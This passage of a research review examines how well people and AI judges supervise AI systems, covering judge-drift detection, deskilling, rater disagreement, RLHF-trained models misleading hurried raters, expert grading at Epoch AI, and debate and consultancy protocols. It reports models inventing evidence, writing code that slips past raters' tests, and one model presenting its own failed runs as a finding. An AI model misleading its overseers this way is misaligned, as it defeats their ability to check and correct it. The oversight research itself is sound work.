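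The method would not catch the rater who missed the news about the Riemann hypothesis. It assumes that the correct answers stay the same while the expert changes, but here the correct answer changed and the rater kept giving the old one. The formula does allow an expert's reliability to differ from case to case, so a system could in principle learn to distrust this rater on recent mathematics. The simulations did not test this, because each simulated expert was equally reliable on every case at a given moment. A verifier with the same outdated belief would confirm the mistake.

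### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

AI judges don't get tired, but their providers can replace or adjust them without notice. Suppose a company has an AI judge score its chatbot's answers, and the average score falls. Either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two cases using "anchors", a fixed set of stored answers that people have already scored.

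The main setup has 200 anchors, which are stored answers with human scores. After every fifth new answer from the chatbot, the current judge rescores one anchor. A change to the chatbot can't affect a stored answer, so if the judge's scores on the anchors move relative to the human scores, the judge must have changed.

Because scores vary by chance, the method needs a way to decide when a movement is large enough. Li treats each new score as a bet that the judge has changed. To test whether it has become stricter, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each score changes the total:

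new total = old total × (1 + stake × (usual gap − current gap)).

The gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, using the human score minus the judge's score instead. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets break even on average, and the chance that a gambler's total ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the monitoring lasts. There are two gamblers for each of the five qualities scored, or ten in all, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10 percent.

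Suppose the judge starts to score everything 0.1 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The rescaled gap then falls by 0.05, and with a stake of 1 the total grows by about 5 percent per bet. Ignoring chance variation, the total passes 100 after 95 bets, which takes about 475 new answers if there is one anchor for every five.

The main monitor, which is separate from the anchors, checks the chatbot's scores for a fall. If the anchors raise an alarm first, or within a set "guard window" after the main monitor does, the conclusion is that the judge changed. Otherwise, an alarm from the main monitor is attributed to the chatbot.

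Li tested this on scored answers from an AI assistant and on summaries of Reddit posts, changing the judge partway through each run. In some runs, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. In others, Li kept the same model but instructed it to score more strictly. The table shows how often the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change.

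| Change and setup | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New model; 50 anchors, one scored every 20 answers | 4 of 60 runs | 4 of 60 |
| New model; 200 anchors, one scored every 5 answers | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter instructions; 200 anchors, guard window of 50 answers | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter instructions; 200 anchors, guard window of 300 answers | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

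When the method failed to detect the new model, it raised no alarm, rather than wrongly attributing a change to the chatbot. This is partly because a lenient judge raises scores, and the main monitor detects only falls. The stricter instructions were a harder test because they could make a healthy chatbot look worse. In half of those runs the chatbot had also become worse, but the method always attributes the change to the judge when both alarms go off close together. A developer who gets that result still has to check the chatbot after fixing the judge.

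A common alternative is to repeat an ordinary statistical test after every new score. On the assistant answers, this raised a false alarm in 75 percent of runs where nothing had changed, compared with 3 percent for the anchors.

The same idea could work for human raters if a developer mixed previously scored items into their work. But people may remember items they have seen before, so the developer would need a larger supply of scored items.

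Fixed items can go out of date. Li warns that if the standard behind the human scores changes, a growing gap no longer shows that the judge is at fault. Suppose an anchor from the spring of 2026 contains the answer that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, which people correctly scored as false. In December, after a proof has been found, a new judge with information about it scores the same answer as true. The gap widens, and if enough anchors concern changed facts, the method detects a change in the judge. The judge has indeed changed, but for the better, and a developer who went back to the old one would restore the outdated score. The old judge would not have triggered an alarm, because its scores still matched the old human scores.

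Anchors whose answers can't change, such as questions about a fixed passage, would reveal a judge that has become stricter or more careless, but not one whose knowledge has become outdated. To detect outdated knowledge, a developer also needs anchors about facts that can change, and someone has to update their scores when those facts change.

### Does using AI erode the skill needed to supervise it?

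The World Economic Forum article argues that people keep their judgment sharp through practice, and that AI is taking that practice away. As a system becomes more capable, its supervisor does less work unaided and becomes less able to notice its mistakes. One of the article's examples is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing any.

This is plausible, but the article cites no study that measured such a loss. Its most striking figure comes from flight simulators, where pilots in some situations made errors about 55 percent of the time even though information that would have revealed the problem was available. Those errors are examples of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, which can affect a pilot whose skills are intact.

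More direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called polyps. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

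Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can develop into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas per patient barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

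The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31 percent lower odds of detecting an adenoma. They had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so they could not rule out other changes at the centers as the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that a heavier workload may have led doctors to search less carefully. The number of colonoscopies, counting those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

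In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result more favorably. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practice that part less and may put the effort into other parts, such as examining blind spots or deciding what to do about a polyp. In their view, this "skill reallocation" becomes dangerous only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. Such reallocation would not make the lower detection rate harmless for patients examined without AI. In a published reply, the colonoscopy researchers called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, likewise treats the result as a signal from a single study, not as an established effect.

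A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

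| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results before and after AI differed significantly, but that doesn't rule out a loss. The experienced group's confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and for them the last phase began on average well over a year after the first, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14.

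The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could fade once the AI is gone. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when the AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks might search less thoroughly on a day without it, even if the underlying skill is intact. The AI had also made little difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rates, so they may have relied on it too little to be affected much when it was removed.

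Both studies measured how well doctors find polyps on their own. A doctor supervising an AI has a slightly different task, which is to notice when the AI has missed a polyp or marked healthy tissue. Doctors who search less thoroughly would probably also catch fewer of the AI's misses, but neither study tested this. A direct test would plant known errors in the AI's markings, show the same recordings to doctors with and without long experience of the AI, and count how many errors each group found. The same design would work for people who rate AI outputs, with mistakes planted in answers or code.

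## What rating studies show about missing expertise

If raters lack the expertise a task needs, a developer can hire people who have it. How much this helps depends on how often experts and ordinary raters choose differently, and on whether the experts agree with each other.

### Experts and crowd workers on the same answers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowd workers with screened experts on MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair of answers. Each judgment counts as A is better, B is better, or a tie.

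The two experts on a pair gave different labels 50.1 percent of the time. For those pairs, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determines the "expert label". Depending on the rule, experts and crowd workers named opposite winners on 2.5 to 29.8 percent of all pairs.

To avoid choosing a rule, Jha based the main result on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The two groups' labels differed on 23.6 percent of these pairs. They named opposite winners on 9.2 percent, and in the remaining disagreements one group named a winner and the other a tie. Pairs on which both groups agree internally are probably easier than average, so Jha treats 9.2 percent as a minimum. A second collection, from a 2023 test of chat models, MT-Bench, gave similar results. The researchers who built the test and the experts they recruited gave different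 labels in 30.5 percent of 246 comparable cases and named opposite winners in 8.5 percent.

These figures don't measure what the crowd workers didn't know. Suppose that every rater, expert or not, prefers the same answer in each pair with probability 0.8. Two raters then both choose it 64 percent of the time and both reject it 4 percent of the time, so they agree 68 percent of the time. If two pairs of raters each agree internally, the chance that they name opposite winners is

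2 × 0.64 × 0.04 / 0.68² = 11 percent.

So a figure close to Jha's could arise even if the two groups were equally skilled. Ruling this out would require knowing how often two pairs of *experts* contradict each other, and MultiPref has only one pair of experts per item. It also has no independent record of which answer was better. The comparison shows that the choice of raters changes many labels, but it can't show that the experts' labels are more accurate.

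### Why the ranking of models survived

Jha also ranked the six models by how often they won, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowd workers'. The two rankings were identical, as they were for the six models in MT-Bench.

A ranking depends on averages, in which opposite changes cancel out. Suppose experts judge that a model wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons. The crowd workers disagree with the experts on 92 of them, counting 50 of the model's wins as losses and 42 of its losses as wins. They therefore give the model 592 wins, and its win rate is only 0.8 percentage points lower.

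In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowd workers changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. Two neighboring models swap ranks only if the difference between their changes is larger than the gap between them. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, which gives models 4.3 points apart about a 5 percent chance of swapping. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart and kept their order despite a 38 percent chance of swapping.

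The table shows Jha's estimates for longer rankings, with the models spread evenly over the same range of win rates.

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbors | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

Jha trusts these estimates partly because a different method, which repeatedly resampled the real comparisons, also gave 28 percent for six models. That match looks like a coincidence, because the real models were not evenly spaced. Four of the five gaps were smaller than 3 points, and with the real gaps, the same calculation gives about 60 percent. The exact chances are doubtful, but it's safe to conclude that a longer ranking is more fragile, because more models have to fit into the same range.

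In training, however, a reward model learns from each comparison, so in the invented example it receives 92 changed labels, not a net change of 8. Jha expects such changes to harm reward models but didn't train any. The harm would depend on which labels change, since systematic errors usually do more damage than random ones. If crowd workers differ from experts mainly by preferring chemistry answers that are confident and subtly wrong, those answers might be too rare to affect any model's overall win rate, but a reward model could still learn to score confident chemistry mistakes highly.

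Jha tested one use of individual labels, which is checking whether an AI judge agrees with people. Three judges with downloadable weights assessed a sample of the MultiPref pairs. The table covers only the pairs where the judge gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped positions.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
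| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd workers. When Jha included the inconsistent verdicts, the differences shrank to 2 to 4 points, and for two of the judges they could be due to chance. Jha first attributed the pattern to noisy labels, but withdrew this explanation because the most consistent judges showed the smallest difference. Another possible explanation is that the judges were trained on crowd workers' preferences, which Jha could not check. Whatever the cause, a developer who reports that a judge "agrees with humans" needs to specify which humans the judge was compared with.

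The order of the answers mattered much more than the choice of raters. When the two answers swapped positions, the judges reversed their verdict on 24 to 45 percent of pairs.

### Three psychiatrists, three standards

Two experts may disagree because one knows less than the other, or because they want different things from a good answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which by interviewing the experts after they finished rating.

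Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 had written 90 responses each. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practicing on other examples. Then each scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

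The main measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or from error. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor and those of 0.75 or more as excellent. The table shows six of the eight qualities and the overall result.

| Quality | One psychiatrist's scores | Average of all three |
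|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Overall | 0.269 | 0.525 |

Averaging over more raters makes the result more repeatable. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average over k raters is

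k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

By this formula, nine psychiatrists would bring the overall figure above 0.75, and the figure for boundaries would need 32. A developer could afford panels of that size for a small test set. But the formula only predicts how closely a second panel of similar psychiatrists would reproduce the average, not whether the average is a sensible standard.

The scores for boundaries show why it might not be. This scale covers how clearly a response explains the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Expert A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. In the interviews, C explained that a response earned a high score only if it reminded users they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

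Neither position depends on a fact that the other psychiatrist missed, so no briefing would resolve their disagreement. The developer has to decide which rule to apply. In Coyne's terms, the developer could leave this choice to the designers or to a representative group of the public, but could not treat it as a factual question that expert testimony can settle. Once someone has chosen the rule, a rater without medical training could check whether a response contains the reminder.

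The interviews also suggested broader differences between the experts. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and gave the highest scores, averaging 4.19. Expert B asked whether the response would encourage the user to seek help, regarded a safe but cold response as a failure, and averaged 3.76. Expert C paid most attention to the user's culture and circumstances and averaged 3.64. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects different professional frameworks, and that averaging the scores produces a standard none of the three holds.

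This explanation is convincing for boundaries and weaker elsewhere. Each framework is represented by one person, so the study can't separate a school of thought from a personal habit, and people can find coherent reasons afterwards for scores they gave on impulse. Jafari and colleagues also treat the two harm scales inconsistently. They define 5 as the best score on every scale, but later take C's high harm scores, about 4.7 and 4.8, to mean that C saw the most potential harm. They cite this as evidence that C's views were coherent. If 5 means best, C saw the least harm, and the scores don't support that argument.

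Much of the disagreement also comes from differences in how strict the psychiatrists were. When A gave a response a 4 for boundaries, C gave it a 2 in 96 percent of cases, but C gave a 2 to 92 percent of all responses. Almost no response met C's standard, so the two didn't rank the responses in opposite orders. Comparing pairs of responses would have removed this difference in strictness, but C might then have had no preference between the two responses in most pairs on boundaries.

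The three psychiatrists disagreed most about responses to hallucinations and suicidal thoughts. Their scores for these responses differed from the group's mean by 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Expert labels were therefore least consistent on some of the topics where a bad response could do the most harm.

Ignorance could still explain part of the result. One of the eight scales, correctness, covers whether a response conforms to the clinical evidence, and agreement on that scale was also poor. A psychiatrist who had missed a change in the evidence might give an up-to-date response a low score. The interviews didn't test the psychiatrists' knowledge, and the study didn't compare their correctness scores with an independent reading of the evidence, so we can't tell how often this happened.

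### Raters who approved more wrong answers

To measure mistakes instead of disagreements, researchers need tasks whose correct answers they know. Wen and colleagues used such reading questions and programming problems to test whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot.

Wen and colleagues trained small models of about 7 billion parameters with RLHF and had raters judge outputs from before and after the training. For the reading questions, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 native English speakers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and they had three minutes per question. For the programming problems, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote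 themselves. Raters earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model had produced an output.

The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

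| Task and reward | Raters' judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate, shown in the last column, rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. Approval of all outputs rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models became barely more accurate. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

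The raters' comments suggested how this happened. After RLHF, the reading model invented evidence or picked the parts of the passage that suited its answer, and defended wrong answers with consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, passed the raters' own tests, and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

This could have happened even if the raters knew the subject. They had three minutes for a passage that takes about 15 minutes to read, so they had to leave much of it unread and rely heavily on the model's account. Missing expertise is a more plausible cause in programming, where an experienced competitive programmer might have thought of tests that the students did not.

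### What the re-examination changed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary RLHF produced these results. They found what they consider major bugs in the code.

In the reading experiments, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. They could reward an argument for sounding right, but they could not check it. The model in training saw only the first 482 tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o assess the shortened passages, and it judged that in about 88 percent of cases they lacked the information needed to settle the question. A model trained this way can rarely earn reward by finding the right answer, but it can learn to argue persuasively for a guess. In the programming experiment, about a third of the problem descriptions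 were cut off. The model also had to fit its program into 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

They then repeated the training for one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. The first run kept the original setup, and again reward went up while accuracy slipped. For the second run, they gave both models the full passage, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that could handle longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts and had the model reason before it answered. The third run kept the new model and prompts but went back to the missing and shortened passages.

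| Run | Passage | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Shortened | Fell slightly, from about 52% to 50% |
| New model and prompts | Full | Rose from 49% to 72% |
| New model and prompts | Shortened | Stayed near 50% |

In the second run, RLHF made the model much more accurate, which reverses the original finding that it made the model more persuasive but no more accurate. Comparing the second and third runs shows that the missing text explains most of this reversal. But accuracy no longer fell in the third run, even though the passages were short again, so either the newer model or the new prompts must have made that difference. Chandna and colleagues didn't test them separately.

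Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the part of the study that involved people. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes could still be more convincing than before, and nobody has measured how often raters would approve them. The two figures people usually quote, 24.1 and 18.3 points, come from the task-specific reading experiment and the programming experiment, neither of which Chandna and colleagues reran. They argue that the task-specific experiment has the same flaws, but are less sure how much the programming result depends on them.

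Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately made the supervision flawed. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They defended shortened inputs as common in widely used training software, but accepted that the richest companies may be able to avoid them. They still describe the deception as unintended because they had not instructed the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues still think the setup pushed the model toward misleading arguments, and that the reported effects are probably much larger than normal training would produce. They object that the original paper presents the method as standard RLHF without mentioning these restrictions. But they agree that training a model for human approval gives it an incentive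 to mislead.

The dispute is about how the model came to be misleading, not whether the raters made the recorded mistakes. Paid raters with an incentive to be right approved about two thirds of the wrong answers from the trained reading models. This is good evidence that persuasive arguments can mislead hurried raters, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such arguments, particularly in today's much larger models.

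### Experts who grade the kind of work they do

Raters do better when they know the job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met that standard. The six included the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so expert graders could still find shortcomings in the strongest models available.

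Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round of the test, in October, had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders checked each result against requirements that a human employee would also have to meet. The leading models of that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of them on average. The requirements they met may have been the easier ones, so the models could not necessarily do 65 percent of the work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it.

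A less careful grader could easily have missed one fault. GPT-6 Astra designed and ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up might well have believed it. To recognize the mistake, a grader had to know how such experiments go wrong and have enough detail about the setup to see that this one had. A second fault was easier to see. Fable 5.1 crammed too much into a chart, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's style to follow. An Epoch designer produced a clean, simple version.

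Epoch's graders and the raters in the reading experiment differed in several ways, including their knowledge of the task, the models they judged and the standard they applied, so comparing them can't show how much expertise alone contributes. Epoch's method also doesn't produce a false positive rate. Measuring one would require someone to know about faults the graders missed, but work counts as good if nobody at Epoch would notice its faults.

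The choice of tasks also makes shortcomings easier to find. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the group keeps removing tasks that models can do, graders will still find something wrong in the tasks that remain. Experts would then seem to keep up with the models even if the range of work they could usefully criticize were shrinking.

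### How outdated knowledge could go unnoticed in these studies

Wen and colleagues' reading questions are about fixed passages, so the error rates can't be applied to facts that have changed. A rater who remembers an outdated fact may reject a correct answer within seconds, no matter how much time they have.

The other studies could contain such mistakes undetected. A MultiPref pair, for example, might contain a current answer and an outdated one. If all four raters know only the old fact, the pair counts as agreement between experts and crowd workers. If only the experts have heard about the change, the pair counts as a difference between the groups and looks the same as a difference in taste. At Epoch, a grader who had missed a recent development could mark a correct statement as an error, which would make the model's score too low.

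A direct test of whether outdated knowledge causes raters' mistakes would use facts that changed on known dates, such as the status of the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers would first ask raters what they believed about each fact, hiding these questions among many others. The answers would separate people with outdated knowledge from those who never learned the fact. Some weeks later, the same people would choose between a current answer and an outdated one that were equally well written, and would also judge similar pairs about facts that had not changed. Half of the raters would receive a one-sentence notice of each change. If outdated knowledge causes the mistakes, people who gave the old answer should make most of them, and the notice should prevent most of these mistakes.

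Existing collections of labels are a poor substitute for such a test, because many don't preserve what each rater chose. Jha looked for other collections in which to compare experts with crowd workers, but had to reject PRISM because only one person judged each conversation, and HelpSteer2 because it provides combined scores without identifying the raters. Even with individual labels, a researcher would need to know when each person gave the label and what they believed at the time.

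## Questioning the model and judging debates

Raters who know too little to judge an answer could question the model that wrote it, or listen to two models argue about it. To test whether this helps, researchers need tasks that the raters can't do alone but whose correct answers somebody knows. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses tasks on which a model does better than most people but worse than experts. The non-experts must work without the experts' help or writings until the experts check the results. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to get only sound medical advice from a language model. The model's training text contains more medical research than any doctor could read, along with much that is outdated or debunked.

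In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version at Anthropic. Stored answers replaced the experts, and participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers high-school to professional subjects. Another answered QuALITY questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story. Everyone answered 100 questions with an unreliable assistant's help and another 100 without it.

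| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who questioned the assistant scored higher than both the assistant and their own unaided attempts. Some turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and asked each one in a new conversation, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. With the stories, they asked the assistant for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

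Participants saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn how far to trust the assistant. An overseer in real use wouldn't have this feedback. Each group had only four people, because Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each who had done too well alone. When a group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was still wrong on 19 percent of exam questions and 12 percent of story questions.

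### When people know what the model doesn't

The exam result may have had little to do with questioning. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the original conversations and found that people who reached the right answer had sent fewer messages, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. People did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This would be expected if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Hard questions could also produce the pattern, since they lead to both more messages and more mistakes.

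That strategy alone could account for the whole gain. Suppose a person either knows an answer or guesses among the four options. To score 57.2 percent unaided, they must know about 43 percent of the answers and guess a quarter of the others correctly. If they accept the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right 57.2 percent of the time, their score is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756.

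The participants scored 75.4 percent. The close match is partly luck, because the model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard. If so, questioning it must have contributed something. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for the stories, where nobody could know the answer in advance and people had to get their information through the assistant.

A person who follows this strategy contributes only the knowledge that the model lacks. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the two together score the same as the model alone, and the person catches none of its mistakes. The strategy does harm when the person's knowledge is outdated. If the Riemann hypothesis had been settled and the person hadn't heard, they would answer that it is still open without consulting the model, replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

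Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In a preliminary one, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about difficult two-choice questions, and half of them also saw the model's arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who only questioned it scored 69 percent and those who also saw the arguments scored 73 percent, so neither group did better than someone who always accepted the model's answer.

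In the main experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time. Each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was right most but not all of the time, and spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. This half scored 73 percent and the other half 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 75 percent, so the freelancers, after about 16 hours of research each, did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

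Doing research raised participants' confidence in wrong answers, although less than it raised their confidence in correct ones. Useful research should, on average, lower confidence in wrong answers. Many participants took a failure to find contradicting evidence as support. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." The research questions GPT-4 suggested were often poor guides, too. For the 12 questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of its suggestions would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

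Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. But every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise that answer caused. The participants trusted the model too much because they lacked the expertise to form their own view, whereas a rater with outdated knowledge is more likely to trust it too little.

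### One adviser or two

Someone who questions a single model hears only one side. In a *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer, and a judge, who may question it, decides whether to believe it. Researchers usually assign the model the wrong answer half the time, to imitate a system that misleads its overseer. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers before the judge decides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

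*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One debater had to argue that the United States banned these flights and so held back an existing market. It pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and that a ban from 1973 kept it off profitable routes across the country. The other debater had to argue that the government only funded research and then gave up. It claimed that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." In a consultancy, a judge might hear only the second speech, and a judge who had forgotten Concorde would find it persuasive.

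The first clear success for debate came from human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, to stand in for future models. Judges answered hard QuALITY questions without seeing the story. The debaters had the story and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

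Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time, since no opponent could quote the passage that contradicted them. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared, and judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies. GPT-4 used fewer quotations and argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges usually noticed.

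In 46 percent of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a more skilled debater might have done. In 29 percent, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition of the judge's. (A single debate could have several faults.)

The next large study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), used models in every role. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued about nine sets of questions before four model judges of different strength. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. But a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat, so comparing debate with the judge answering alone is more informative.

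| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden from the judge | Same comparison, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate clearly helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, but judges did best when they could read the text themselves. When no text was hidden, debate seldom made up for the judge's weaker reasoning or knowledge.

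Kenton and colleagues also studied "open consultancy", in which a model argues for the answer it would choose itself, as is closer to ordinary use. Weak judges accepted most of the consultant's wrong answers. They noticed wrong answers much more often when an opponent argued against the consultant, but were also somewhat more likely to reject correct ones. The extra rejections may be acceptable in training, where approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. The case is less clear with human judges, since Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy by one of the leading models.

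### When a critic helps

If nothing is hidden from the judge, it needs help checking an answer rather than finding evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this situation with programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. A critic then decides whether it agrees, so neither model has to argue for something it rejects. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic.

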